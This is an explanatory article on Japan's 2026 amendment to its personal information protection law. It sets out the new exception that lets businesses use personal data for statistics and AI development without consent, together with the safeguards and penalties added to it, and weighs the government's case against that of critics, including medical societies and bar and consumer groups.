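# Safeguards and penalties in Japan's 2026 privacy amendment for AI data use

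## Japan's privacy law and what the 2026 amendment changed

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) is Japan's general privacy law. Enacted in May 2003 and fully in effect since 2005, it governs how companies and public bodies collect, use and share information about individuals. It also applies to foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services. In July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act to let businesses use personal data without consent to make statistics and develop AI. The amendment also added protections for children and for facial data, the Act's first administrative fines, and heavier criminal penalties. Most of these changes have not yet taken effect.

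The Personal Information Protection Commission (個人情報保護委員会, "the Commission") enforces the Act. Before 2015, each minister supervised the industries under their own ministry. The reform of that year created the Commission and transferred the ministers' powers to it, according to an official outline of the bill, *個人情報の保護に関する法律及び行政手続における特定の個人を識別するための番号の利用等に関する法律の一部を改正する法律案*. In its latest annual report to the Diet, *令和７年度年次報告* (2026), the Commission describes its mission as protecting individuals' rights and interests from an independent, expert standpoint, while taking account of how useful personal information is to new industries and the wider economy.

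The Commission writes binding regulations (Commission rules) that fill in what the Act leaves open, and it also publishes guidelines. To enforce the Act, it can escalate from informal guidance to a formal recommendation and then to an order. Until the amendment takes effect, it cannot impose monetary sanctions itself. For most violations, a company faces criminal penalties only if it continues after receiving an order, and a company that stops in time keeps whatever it earned from the violation.

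Japan amends the APPI fairly regularly because the law itself calls for regular reviews. The 2015 reform required the government to review the Act every three years in light of international trends, advances in information technology and the growth of industries that use personal information. According to a government presentation, *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律について* (2020), the 2020 amendment was the first to result from such a review. That amendment has its own review clause, which the Commission (個人情報保護委員会) quotes in its paper on the current review, *「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討」の今後の検討の進め方について* (2025). The clause requires a review, but the government has to change the law only if it sees a need.

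The current review of the law began in November 2023. The Commission published interim findings in June 2024 and received 2,448 comments from 1,731 organisations, businesses and individuals. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the review then took longer than expected. It also became part of a larger government programme. In June 2025 the Cabinet tied the amendment to its policy on data use, and in December its basic plan for AI called for effective enforcement and for consent rules that would make statistical AI development easier. The Commission set out the resulting package on 9 January 2026 in its policy outline, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (個人情報保護委員会, 2026).

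### Categories of data and the old consent rules

The Act's limits on how a business may use data depend on the data's category. Personal information is information about a living individual that could identify them, either directly or through easy cross-checking with other records. It becomes personal data once a business files it in a searchable database, and the main restrictions on sharing apply from that point. Retained personal data is personal data that the business has authority to disclose, correct or delete. A person's right to demand that a business stop using data covers only retained personal data.

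Sensitive information, which the Act calls "special care-required personal information", covers details that can lead to discrimination, such as a person's creed, medical history or criminal record. Lighter rules apply to personal-related information, which concerns a person but does not identify anyone by itself, such as a browsing history attached to a device.

The amendment adds two categories of information. "Contactable personal-related information" is information that can be used to reach a particular person, such as a phone number, an email address or an online identifier, even if the holder does not know who that person is. "Specified biometric personal information" contains a code derived from bodily features that a business can capture cheaply, without special technology and without the person readily noticing. The main example is facial feature data, meaning the measurements of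 the eyes, nose, mouth and so on that software extracts to identify someone. An ordinary photograph of a face is outside this category, according to *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a law-firm guide by the attorney Masayuki Watanabe (渡邉, 2026).

Japan's privacy law has never required consent as a general rule. A business can collect and use ordinary personal information without it, as long as it specifies its purpose and tells people what it is. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) lists when consent is required: acquiring sensitive information, providing personal data to third parties, transferring data abroad, and changing the stated purpose. Two of these requirements were obstacles for AI developers in particular.

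Article 20(2) prohibits businesses from acquiring sensitive information without the person's consent unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions already covered material published by the person concerned, a public body or the press, but not everything that others had put online. A developer who scrapes text from the web cannot easily tell which material is exempt, and has no practical way to ask for consent from everyone whose illness or conviction appears on a page. The Commission raised this problem with OpenAI in June 2023. According to 渡邉, the Commission asked the company to delete sensitive information, or make the individuals unidentifiable, before turning the collected data into training datasets.

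Under Article 27(1), a business also needs a person's prior consent to provide their personal data to a third party, unless a specific exception applies, such as a legal duty to disclose, a threat to someone's life, or certain academic research. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) notes that foreign companies are often surprised that the APPI, unlike European law, has no "legitimate interests" ground on which a business could share data after weighing its own needs against the individual's. A business may send data to a contractor without consent, since the contractor does not count as a third party, but the contractor may use the data only for that job. Companies that wanted to pool their customers' records and analyse them together therefore generally had to ask those customers for consent. There is also an opt-out procedure, used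 by traders in name lists, under which a business notifies the Commission, publishes what it intends to share and stops if a person objects.

### The statistics exception and what came with it

The amendment removes the consent requirement for the "creation of statistics, etc.", which means analysing a large body of information to find its trends or properties. The results must not be information about any individual, and Commission rules must list the activity as posing little risk to people's rights. AI development qualifies if it meets these conditions. Training a general model on large amounts of data may do so, in 渡邉's reading, while an AI that scores individual job applicants in principle does not. For qualifying work, Article 30-2(1) lets a business collect sensitive information that is already public at the moment of collection, and Article 30-2(5) lets it share personal data with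 another business or a public body that needs the data for such work. Both provisions require publishing what the data is for, using it only for that purpose and not passing it on. Sharing also requires a written agreement. 個人情報保護委員会's *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026), the Commission's paper of 1 October 2026, gives two reasons for the change: demand is growing for analysis across data that several businesses hold, and results that no longer correspond to particular people are unlikely to harm them.

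The Diet attached the following protections and penalties:

- Where the Act calls for consent or notice, a business must in principle deal with the legal representative (usually a parent) of anyone under 16 (Article 40-2).
- Data about under-16s is open to a suspension request, a demand that a business stop using, delete or stop sharing it, without proof that the business broke the law (Article 35(9)).
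- Businesses and legal representatives must give priority to the child's best interests (Article 58-3).
- A business that handles facial feature data must make that fact and its purpose known beforehand (Article 21-2).
- People can make a suspension request about their facial feature data even if the business has done nothing unlawful (Article 35(7)).
- Businesses can no longer share facial feature data through the opt-out procedure (Article 27(2)).
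- Contractors come under a direct duty not to use the data they receive beyond the work they took on (Article 30-3).
- Nobody handling contactable personal-related information may obtain it by deceit or use it in ways likely to encourage unlawful or unjust acts (Article 31-2).
- A business that shares data through the opt-out procedure must first check who the recipient is and what the recipient wants it for (Article 27(7)).
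- The Commission can order a business to notify the people affected by a violation, and can ask third parties such as hosting companies to help stop one (Articles 148 and 148-2).
- For certain serious violations affecting more than 1,000 people, the Commission can impose an administrative fine equal to what the business gained (Article 148-3).
- Maximum criminal penalties for misusing personal information databases rise, and obtaining personal information by fraud, force or similar means for gain or to cause harm becomes an offence in itself (Articles 178 to 180).

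Some other parts of the package loosen the rules. A business will no longer need consent where the circumstances make it clear that the use is not against the person's wishes, as when a booking site passes a guest's name to the hotel. It also won't have to notify people individually of a data leak that poses little risk to them, provided it takes substitute measures. 渡邉 describes the design as opening the entrance and strengthening the exit, and argues that it is not deregulation because the exception carries heavy duties. This fairly describes the design on paper, but whether the exit is strong enough depends largely on rules that the Commission has yet to write.

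### From policy outline to law

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | The Commission publishes its policy outline |
| 7 April 2026 | The Cabinet approves the bill and submits it to the Diet |
| 21 May 2026 | A committee of the House of Representatives approves the bill |
| 26 May 2026 | The full House of Representatives passes it |
| 8 July 2026 | A committee of the House of Councillors approves it |
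| 10 July 2026 | The full House of Councillors passes it, completing enactment |
| 17 July 2026 | The government promulgates it as Act No. 56 of 2026 |
| 17 January 2027 | Some penalty provisions take effect |
| 16 July 2028 at the latest | The main body of the amendment takes effect |

The Cabinet approved the bill in April and sent it to the House of Representatives. It was enacted three months later, though some trade publications have mistaken the April approval for enactment.

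The provisions that start on 17 January 2027 include the tougher criminal penalties, the new offence of wrongful acquisition, and a ban on lying to a business that checks a recipient's identity before sharing data under the opt-out procedure. The administrative fines start instead with the main body of the amendment, which also contains the statistics exception and the rules on children and facial data, so businesses will not be able to use the exception before the fines exist. The Cabinet must set that starting date by Cabinet Order and had not done so when A&O Shearman summarised the law on 3 September. The firm's summary gives 17 July 2028 as the latest possible date, a day later than 渡邉 does, but the Act counts its two years from the day of promulgation itself, so the last possible day is 16 July.

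Meanwhile, the Commission is drafting the detailed rules. On 31 July it published a plan of next steps, including a roadmap to the law's entry into force, according to Yoshida (2026) in *改正個人情報保護法に備える*, a guide for corporate IT departments. On 26 August it outlined plans for a Cabinet Order to set how fines are calculated and for Commission rules to set the conditions for using data without consent for statistics and AI training, as MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026) reported. The October paper covered the statistics exception, contractors' duties and the reporting of leaks, and left enforcement for later meetings. The committees of both houses also attached supplementary resolutions of 14 points each on how they expect the government to apply the law. The resolutions are not binding, but 渡邉 expects them to strongly influence the rules.

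### The question that divides the parties

The dispute is over whether conditions on data use, backed by sanctions, can protect people as well as the right to refuse did. It became sharpest over sharing between businesses, where the data need not already be public. That limit applies only to collection under Article 30-2(1). Under questioning in the House of Representatives on 12 May, the government confirmed that a business could share a patient's unpublished medical history, with the name still on it, without the patient's consent if the recipient used it only for statistics or permitted kinds of AI development.

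The government and the Commission consider the safeguards sufficient. In their view, the risk to a person comes mainly from decisions and disclosures about that person, and the exception allows neither. The output must not be linked to any individual, and a business that uses the data for another purpose faces a fine.

Opponents in the Diet answer that safeguards cannot replace consent, especially for sensitive information. An unsuccessful amendment in the House of Councillors would have removed such information from the exception. *個人情報保護法改定案が可決* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, described the bill as a serious retreat in the protection of personal information. The objection concerns the stage before any model or table exists, when identifiable records pass to a company that the people in them never chose.

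A third position accepts the exception but criticizes the enforcement. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative and information law, comes close to this position in a late May interview, BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026). He saw the bill as an attempt to balance regulation and relaxation, and its steps towards real enforcement as its best feature, but he thought it did not go far enough. He would have let the Commission issue orders without first making a recommendation, because information leaked onto the internet is so hard to erase. He noted that under the old rules the Commission had issued just one emergency order in about twenty years.

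## The government's case that the safeguards are enough

The Commission's argument for dropping consent starts from how a use of data affects the person concerned. In its January 2026 policy outline, the Commission said it had returned to the basics of the Act, including whether handling data affects a person's rights and how well businesses govern the data they hold. On this view, consent is one way to prevent harm. Where a use can do the person little harm, requiring consent imposes a heavy burden for little added protection, and other rules can protect the person instead.

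### Results that concern nobody in particular

The statistics exception covers only work that produces general findings, which cannot by themselves be used to make a decision about a particular person. For example, ten hospitals might combine their records and find that a drug works less well in patients over 70. Nobody could use that finding alone to refuse one particular patient a loan or a job. Ministers and officials told the Diet that the exception does not cover scoring individuals or reusing the data for advertising or sales aimed at them, according to 渡邉's newsletter on the debates, *国会審議状況のご報告* (2026). If the output is applied to an individual, the business still needs consent, even if it calls the project "AI training". People therefore keep their existing right to refuse the uses that affect them most directly.

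The government's supporters can also point out that the old rules treated similar statistical work differently. Under the Commission's published guidance, a business did not have to list making statistics among the purposes for which it held data. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, cited that guidance in its comments on the Commission's draft ideas, *「個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方（案）について」に対する意見* (2025). A supermarket chain could therefore study its own customers' purchases freely. To study them together with a pharmacy chain's records, it generally needed those customers' consent, even though the final table might reveal no more about any of them. The difference is that another company sees the records, and the limits on use and onward sharing apply to that company.

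### Why asking everyone does not work

Administrative law scholar Katsuya Uga calls the exception the main point of the relaxation. He told BUSINESS LAWYERS that developers cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so the old rule caused the most hesitation among the most conscientious companies. He saw a similar obstacle to pooling data, because developers need large datasets from other organisations and getting consent from everyone in them is so difficult that the rule was holding back AI development.

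The lawyer Yoichiro Itakura gave an example of the old rule in his February 2026 seminar talk, *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状* (板倉, 2026). An AI developer could collect a person's own social media post saying they had caught a cold, but could not lawfully collect a friend's equally public post saying the same thing about them without that person's consent.

The Commission's 2023 notice to OpenAI went further than the deletion before training described above. It asked the company to try to avoid collecting sensitive information, and then to reduce whatever it had still collected as soon as possible. The second request makes sense only if the Commission expected some sensitive information to be collected. The regulator's practical demands no longer matched the strict rule, and a developer who followed the rule literally could not safely scrape at all. The ban protects few people if careful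 companies give up their projects to obey it while careless ones scrape anyway.

The Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)* also says that consent is hard to obtain at scale, and it describes reliance on the Act's exceptions as a recurring problem. It is less clear how many projects companies gave up, because the evidence comes from lawyers' and companies' experience and nobody gives a figure.

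### Limits on use in place of permission

Under the old rules, a company that received shared data with people's consent could use it for any lawful purpose it had specified, including scoring and advertising. A company that receives data under the exception may use it for only one kind of purpose, and it risks a fine if it breaches the duties described earlier. The government claims that these duties protect a patient better than a consent form the patient signed without reading, because they bind the company regardless of what the patient understood.

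The Commission's enforcement of the Act gives this argument some support. 板倉 notes that most of its administrative guidance has concerned security and the supervision of contractors, and that it has done almost nothing to police consent or the purposes of use. People are therefore giving up a right that the regulator seldom defended. But this record also weakens the government's case, because the new limits are themselves rules about purpose, and the same regulator will have to enforce them.

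Opponents in the Diet proposed letting only certified businesses use the exception. Japan already has such a system for medical research data, under the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act (次世代医療基盤法). Members of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance (中道改革連合) complained that the general privacy law would be looser than the special law on medical data, because an uncertified company could obtain patient records for AI development. According to 渡邉, the government answered that the two laws have different aims. It said that the APPI covers every sector, that the exception covers only statistical work, and that requiring certification up front would defeat the purpose of encouraging data use.

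This answer is coherent, but it is about convenience more than safety. The government also accepts certification in some cases. The Diet debated the privacy bill alongside a bill on data held by public bodies. As 板倉 described that plan in February, a business wanting to use the data would submit a project plan to the Digital Agency for approval. The government evidently judged that the same step would be too burdensome across the private sector. It therefore has to rely on catching companies that misuse data, because it decided against vetting them first.

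The government gave a similar reason for not requiring hospitals to strip names from every record before sharing it. The responsible minister told the Diet that removing a name from a neat table is easy, but that much medical data is unstructured and a blanket duty would burden the hospitals that supply it. He could have added that matching one patient's records across two hospitals requires something that identifies the patient in both. The government did accept a limit, and sharing names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to remove will be unlawful.

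### Matsumoto on the cost of delay

Hisashi Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor who became digital minister in October 2025, answered for the bill. His interest in the subject came partly from medicine. In an early interview, Jiji Press' *New Digital Minister Seeks National Debate on Medical Data Use* (2025), he recalled being "frustrated" many times by the difficulty of using medical data, and argued that better drug development would greatly benefit Japan. He said he wanted to make the data easier to use, but that protecting personal information mattered too. During the Diet debates, he gave the example of following images of pancreatic cancer over time, for which a developer doesn't need the patient's name.

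His later statements emphasised national competition more. After the Cabinet approved the bill in April, he spoke of making Japan "the easiest place in the world to develop AI apps", a remark that Biometric Update's *Japan introduces new rules on biometric data in APPI amendment bill* took from The Register. The news site DIGIT quoted his warning that Japan would face "a very big obstacle to the development, and utilisation of AI" without a change in the law. Reuters' *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026) reported that on 5 June, with the bill before the House of Councillors, he told reporters that Japan had to press ahead or become an "AI colony". He said the change was meant to keep Japan from falling behind.

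For Matsumoto, then, caution also does harm, because patients wait longer for a drug and Japan ends up renting its AI from abroad. The delay for patients is a real concern, and consent rules take little account of it. Dependence on foreign AI is a weaker argument for the exception, because foreign companies may use the exception too if they have systems in place to comply with Japanese law. 渡邉 records that members of two other parties raised nearly the same fear against the government, saying that access for foreign firms would turn Japan into a "digital colony". The government replied that the exception leaves the rules on sending data abroad as strict as before.

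### What business groups asked for

Business groups had been pressing for a change of direction well before Matsumoto took office. In April 2024 eight associations, including Keidanren and the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, issued a joint paper, *個人情報保護法の3年ごと見直しに対する意見* (日本経済団体連合会ほか, 2024). They said it was essential to combine data protection with data use, but feared that a review every three years would in practice only add new restrictions before companies had adjusted to the last ones.

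Keidanren welcomed the Commission's March 2025 draft of the exception but wanted it to be broader. The draft limited the exception to "general-purpose" analytical results. Keidanren asked for those words to be removed, arguing that the type of result no longer matters once it has no link to a particular person. The definition in the Act does not contain them. Keidanren also argued that recipients should be able to pass the data on to others who accept the same conditions, and that a company collecting sensitive information that is already public should not have to publish anything about it. It lost on these two points. The enacted exception is therefore narrower than its main supporters wanted, which supports the government's denial that it simply gave business what it asked for.

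The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), which also signed the joint paper, supported the draft in its own comments, *「個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方（案）について」に関する意見* (2025), and gave the most concrete account of what companies would do with the exception:

- A contractor that processes data for several hospitals and care homes could combine their records and publish research on them.
- It could also train a generative model on the records to suggest exercise and meals that prolong healthy life, and sell the model back to the hospitals.
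- Companies in one group could build a shared advertising algorithm from all their customers' behaviour.
- Competing firms could train a fraud detector on each other's cases of honest and fraudulent use.

The fraud detector is the government's strongest example, since no single firm sees enough fraud to train one well and few fraudsters would consent. It is less clear whether the exception covers the advertising algorithm. The model itself may contain no link to any customer, but its whole purpose is to decide what individuals see, and the government has told the Diet that advertising aimed at individuals is outside the exception. The Commission rules determine whether building the tool is permitted even though using it on a named customer would not be.

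The association disagreed with the government on sanctions. It "strongly" opposed administrative fines, which it expected to discourage data use further, and it opposed letting consumer groups sue on people's behalf. That position is consistent if one believes the exception is harmless even without penalties. But the government tells the public that giving up consent is safe because penalties enforce the limits, and some of the exception's strongest supporters tried to keep those penalties out of the law.

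### The comparison with Europe

Uga also observed that the Trump administration leans heavily towards promoting AI development, and that the European Union too is changing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to make room for AI. The EU change he meant is the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

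The part that concerns personal data is still a proposal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They support a new article that would let developers process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that many developers already rely on that ground, but its use for training is legally disputed, and the article would settle the matter. The European Parliament is not expected to adopt its position until February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate a common text. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that Parliament's members were still far apart in early October. The privacy group noyb has attacked the member states' version in *EU Member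 States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026).

The comparison partly supports the government's case, because even in the EU, whose privacy law many people treat as the strict model, most governments no longer think AI training should depend on consent. But it does not show that Japan's conditions are equivalent to the EU's. Under the current GDPR, individuals can object when a company relies on legitimate interest. The GDPR also requires a case-by-case weighing of interests, which Japan's exception replaces with a fixed class of permitted work. However, Japan's exception is narrower than the European article. It covers only making statistics or a model with no link to particular people, while the European article would also cover running an AI system.

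### What has to be true for the argument to hold

The government's case depends on the results being unlinked from individuals. It told the Diet that the risk of re-identification is extremely low, because the results must be more general than even the anonymised data the Act already recognises. The Japan Association of New Economy noted that, by some accounts, removing personal information from an AI model completely is difficult, and it asked the Commission to allow such models anyway if developers prevent them from giving the information out. That would be a different test from the one the government defended, because it would rely on filtering the model's output instead of requiring the results themselves to be unlinked from individuals.

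The two houses' supplementary resolutions, reprinted in the Commission's October paper, also differ in emphasis here. Both committees asked the government not to discourage AI development excessively. The House of Representatives committee warned against reading the definition so narrowly that the exception shrinks. Seven weeks later, the House of Councillors committee asked only for a "proper" reading, and told the government to take full account of the risk that a model identifies someone or infers their sensitive information.

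Someone also has to notice when a company breaks the limits. A recipient that uses hospital records to score customers does so inside its own systems, and the patients, whom nobody asked for consent, have little reason to suspect it. Because companies need no certification, the Commission will not have examined the recipient beforehand. The published notices will help the Commission know where to look, and the House of Councillors committee wants it to monitor the notices and demand reports from companies. But the notices cover only what companies admit to doing.

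Finally, the penalties have to deter violations. The government described the first fines as a "small start" and promised to examine their level and scope at the next three-year review. Business groups' fear of fines is weak evidence that the enacted ones will work, because the groups were objecting to a broader scheme than the Diet passed. The fines and the exception take effect together, so companies will already be sharing records without consent when the first evidence of whether the fines deter becomes available.

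## The critics' case that the safeguards do not replace consent

Critics object that before anyone can build a harmless table or model, a hospital, employer or association hands over records about real people without asking them. A company those people never dealt with then has a record of a diagnosis, conviction or belief that they may have confided to only one doctor or organisation. The company may be penalised if it misuses the record, but it will still know what it learned from it.

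### What the government confirmed on 12 May

The part of the exception about web scraping covers only sensitive information that is already public, so the exception's wider reach was easy to miss. In a House of Representatives committee on 12 May 2026, the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance asked about unpublished records. It feared that medical histories could go to the state, local governments, companies and even sole traders as raw data, with names and addresses attached. 渡邉 records that the government agreed the exception allowed this, as long as the recipient used the records only for the permitted work.

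Two other sources support the official's statement. A day earlier, Ochiai (2026), in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, had explained that businesses could share personal information whether or not its source was public, and that the provision might be widely used in medicine. The Commission's October paper confirms that a recipient may acquire sensitive information this way without consent.

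Most of the debate was about hospitals, but the provision applies to any business that holds personal data. *許されぬ本人同意抜きの提供* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper しんぶん赤旗, lists the contents of the sensitive category, including race, belief, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime. Medical history includes psychiatric illness, dementia and sexually transmitted disease. The party opposed the bill, but the list describes the category fairly.

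The company may not use such records to score people or sell to them, but its staff can still read the records.

### A right to decide who knows

The two sides disagree about what privacy law protects. The Commission treats consent as one way of preventing harm, so it considers consent unnecessary when a use is harmless. Many critics believe that people have a right to decide who knows private things about them, whether or not harm follows. In their view, if a therapist gave a software firm session notes with a patient's name on them, the patient would lose that choice even if the firm only counted the words.

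Min-iren (全日本民医連), a national federation of hospitals and clinics, made this argument in *改定個人情報保護法の成立に強い懸念を表明し早急な見直しを求めます* (2026), published three days after the law passed. It derives a right to control one's own information from the constitutional right to privacy, and objects that an administrative judgement has curtailed that control. Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the House of Councillors, made much the same argument to the committee before its vote on 8 July, according to しんぶん赤旗.

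The Japan Federation of Bar Associations (日本弁護士連合会), to which all practising lawyers in Japan belong, finds the APPI's reference to individuals' "rights and interests" vague. In its *医療等情報の利活用の在り方に関する意見書* (2026), the federation asks for a separate medical privacy law stating that the protection of personal information is a fundamental right, as the EU's Charter does. The opinion concerns a national health data system that the government may propose in 2027, but its reasoning also applies to the statistics exception. The federation argues that making someone's medical information accessible to outside users, regardless of that person's wishes, is already a problem because the information is so sensitive.

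This argument, taken to its limit, would rule out every use of data without consent. Japanese law has never gone that far, and the bar federation accepts exceptions where the need for the data outweighs the disadvantage to the person. For medical data, it would ask whether the records are adequately de-identified, whether a review has approved the purpose and the risks, and whether the person could at least opt out. The statistics exception guarantees none of these. Names may stay in the records where the work needs them, no outside body reviews the project, and patients have no general right to opt out. A critic can therefore reject the exception and still accept some uses of data without consent.

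Critics apply the same reasoning to information that is already public. Ryo Koriyama questioned the government on the bill in the House of Councillors for the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party. A 13 June briefing from Koriyama's office points out that information can be public without the person having agreed to its use in AI training (郡山りょう事務所, 2026). In Itakura's example of the two posts about a cold, the person never chose to publish the friend's post, and a friend can reveal a psychiatric diagnosis just as easily.

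### Risks before a model exists

The editorial in しんぶん赤旗 also argues that even if a finished model identifies nobody, the raw records used to build it still exist and can be stolen or misused. Witnesses in both houses said that training a model does not itself anonymise the data.

Genetic data widen the damage because, as 全日本民医連 notes, they can affect relatives as well as the patient. This is awkward for both sides, since a patient's consent would not cover those relatives either. It does strengthen the case for de-identifying such records before they leave the hospital, which the federation regards as the minimum the law should require.

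On 18 June, Japan's umbrella body for medical societies and its medical informatics association sent the Commission a joint protest, 日本医学会連合's *２０２６年 個人情報保護法改正案「統計・AI 例外（第 30 条の 2 第 5 項）」を懸念する意見書* (2026). They complained that the bill had no way to assess beforehand whether a recipient would keep the data safe and refrain from misusing it. As they understood the government's answers, the hospital was responsible for judging the recipient, and the fine imposed after a violation was the safeguard. They objected that this arrangement does not protect patients from harm when something goes wrong or lighten the hospital's burden.

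The societies' claim that the recipient's security duties were left to guidelines looks overstated against the enacted law. The Commission's October paper cites Articles 23 and 30-2(14) of the Act as the basis for those duties, and the Commission plans to require recipients to prevent the restoration of original data and delete what they no longer need. The societies' complaint about timing still holds. Nobody outside the two businesses checks the recipient before the records move, and poor security alone does not lead to a fine.

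The societies wanted the law to limit sharing to the minimum data needed and to require security measures from recipients, with certification as one possible method. They expected that minimising the data would in practice remove direct identifiers. Neither change would have restored consent. The societies were among the best-informed critics, and they would probably have accepted the exception with these stronger safeguards.

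### Distrust as an obstacle to research

Several people who work with medical data told the Diet or the Commission that distrust is a bigger obstacle to medical AI than consent, which the government presents as the obstacle.

Tomohiro Kuroda, a professor at Kyoto University Hospital, was one of four expert witnesses before the House of Councillors committee on 19 June. According to しんぶん赤旗's *「統計特例」に懸念の声* (2026), he said that the exception brought no benefit, made the system less safe and risked losing the trust of the public, hospitals and research institutions abroad. He said his own hospital would be too scared to supply patients' data. According to the newspaper's editorial, he also saw no need for named records in developing new treatments and warned that the change would make Japan fall behind other countries. Both accounts come from a party that was campaigning against the bill, but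 they agree with the medical societies' protest the day before.

That protest cites two precedents, Australia's My Health Record in 2019 and England's National Health Service in 2021. In both cases, many people opted out when the government extended the sharing of health records. Patients in Japan will have no comparable way to opt out of the exception. They can complain, change hospitals, or tell their doctor less. 全日本民医連 fears that some will put off seeing a doctor or refuse to take part in research.

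This remains a forecast, because the exception is not yet in force and nobody has measured how many Japanese patients would behave this way. But its premise is widely shared. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a Kyoto University professor who supported the bill, told the same hearing that data cannot circulate without a foundation of trust. A Cabinet Office panel on medical data recorded similar opinions in 内閣府's *国民・患者の理解と協働、情報連携基盤の在り方等、費用負担について* (2026), including that secondary use had stalled because society had not reached consensus or trust, and that haste would become the greatest obstacle if it bred distrust. The bar federation traces the warning about haste to the Japan Medical Association, the main doctors' body.

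The medical societies do not appear to oppose data use in general. In May 2022 the same umbrella body complained to the Commission that privacy rules were too strict, in 日本医学会連合's *個人情報保護法改正に伴う臨床研究の課題について* (2022). The Commission did not consider most hospitals academic research institutions, so their doctors needed each patient's consent even for studies that only observed past cases. The federation said this made such studies practically impossible. The 2026 amendment addresses that complaint separately from the statistics exception. As Ochiai explains, Article 16(9) now expressly counts hospitals as academic research institutions. This gives some support to Kuroda's claim that medicine did not need the statistics exception, at least for research that hospitals run themselves. It does little to help a company that wants to build a diagnostic product.

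Some who worry about the amendment acknowledge that companies face a real difficulty. 湯淺 (2026) warns of privacy violations and crime in *｢個人情報保護法改正｣でAI開発は進むが･･･"本人の同意なし"でデータ利用→高まる｢プライバシー侵害｣｢犯罪｣のリスク*, but also describes a persistent view that Japan lags in AI partly because training data is hard to collect.

The medical societies also feared that, because of the new exception, Japan could lose the EU's recognition of its rules on medical research data as equivalent to the GDPR. They say that Japan narrowed its academic exemption in an earlier reform to gain this recognition, and that Article 89 of the GDPR allows statistical use only with data minimisation and legal controls. Ochiai thinks that the package as a whole, with its fines and its rules on children and biometric data, brings Japan closer to the GDPR in how intensively it supervises companies. Both could be right because they are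 judging different parts of the law, and stronger supervision in general would not resolve a European objection to named medical records moving without a minimisation rule.

Chisako Gono, secretary-general of 全国消費者団体連絡会, a national federation of consumer groups, told the hearing that the bill would greatly damage the protection of individuals. She cited the weaker consent principle, the reduced fines and the lack of a right for groups to sue. She said consumers had complained that businesses with self-checkout machines would not tell them whether the machines collected facial data. If customers cannot get an answer from a shop they are standing in, they are unlikely to learn what a company they have never heard of does with their records. According to the newspaper's account, the fourth witness, the lawyer Ishikawa of Nishimura & Asahi, spoke mainly about the sanctions and said that fines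 would not make companies hold back.

### The stricter law for medical data

Japan's Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, in force since May 2018, already allowed research on medical records without each patient's prior consent. INNERVISION (2024), a medical imaging magazine, describes the process. A hospital notifies patients, who can opt out, and passes the remaining records to a state-certified operator. A university or drug company then applies to the operator, which examines whether the purpose serves the public and the method is suitable. If so, the operator links each patient's records from different hospitals, anonymises them and supplies the result.

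The medical data law weakens one practical argument for the new exception, that matching a patient's records across hospitals requires identifying details. Matching does require them, but under that law only a vetted intermediary sees them. The Diet had therefore already addressed this problem without having named records sent to the company developing the product.

The bar federation's opinion also draws a comparison with the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025 that takes full effect in 2029. The regulation allows health data to be reused for listed purposes, including statistics and training medical AI, and forbids uses such as setting insurance premiums, credit scoring and marketing.

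| | Medical data law | Statistics exception | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the use | An operator certified by four ministers | The businesses themselves | A public health data access body |
| What the developer receives | Anonymised or pseudonymised records | Records that may include names if the work needs them | Processed data, used in a secure environment |
| What the patient can do | Opt out after being notified | Look for the published notice; no general opt-out | Opt out of secondary use |

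郡山りょう事務所 also notes in its briefing that staff of certified operators commit a crime if they break confidentiality, but it finds no equivalent duty for those who receive records under the exception.

Opponents called the amendment a reversal because it made the general law looser than the special one. The government replied that certification would discourage data use, which explains why a retailer analysing purchases should not need it, but not why medical records needed a second, easier route. A company that can get records directly from a hospital has less reason to apply to a certified operator and accept its conditions.

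The European comparison also complicates the government's case. In the Digital Omnibus, most EU governments support AI training without consent, but the EU has kept both an opt-out and prior review for health records. Japan's patients do have one advantage, because Japanese hospitals remain free to refuse to supply data, whereas the European regulation obliges hospitals to supply it.

### What medical confidentiality leaves the hospital to decide

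That freedom matters because doctors have an older duty of secrecy to their patients. Article 134 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime for doctors, pharmacists, midwives and members of certain other professions to disclose secrets learned at work without good reason. Separate laws bind nurses. In 日本医師会's *個人情報保護法個別法（医療分野）の立法に関する日本医師会意見* (2012), the Japan Medical Association said that keeping patients' secrets mattered far more than promoting data use, especially where the processing was for profit. It wanted patients told about statistical use wherever possible, even when a doctor could presume their consent, because statistics bring them no direct benefit. In 2026 the association called the direction of the amendment "extremely dangerous" (極めて危険), according to both the party editorial and the business magazine FACTA's *「個情法」改悪* (2026). The editorial reports that 全国保険医団体連合会, a federation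 of doctors and dentists in the public insurance system, wanted the bill scrapped.

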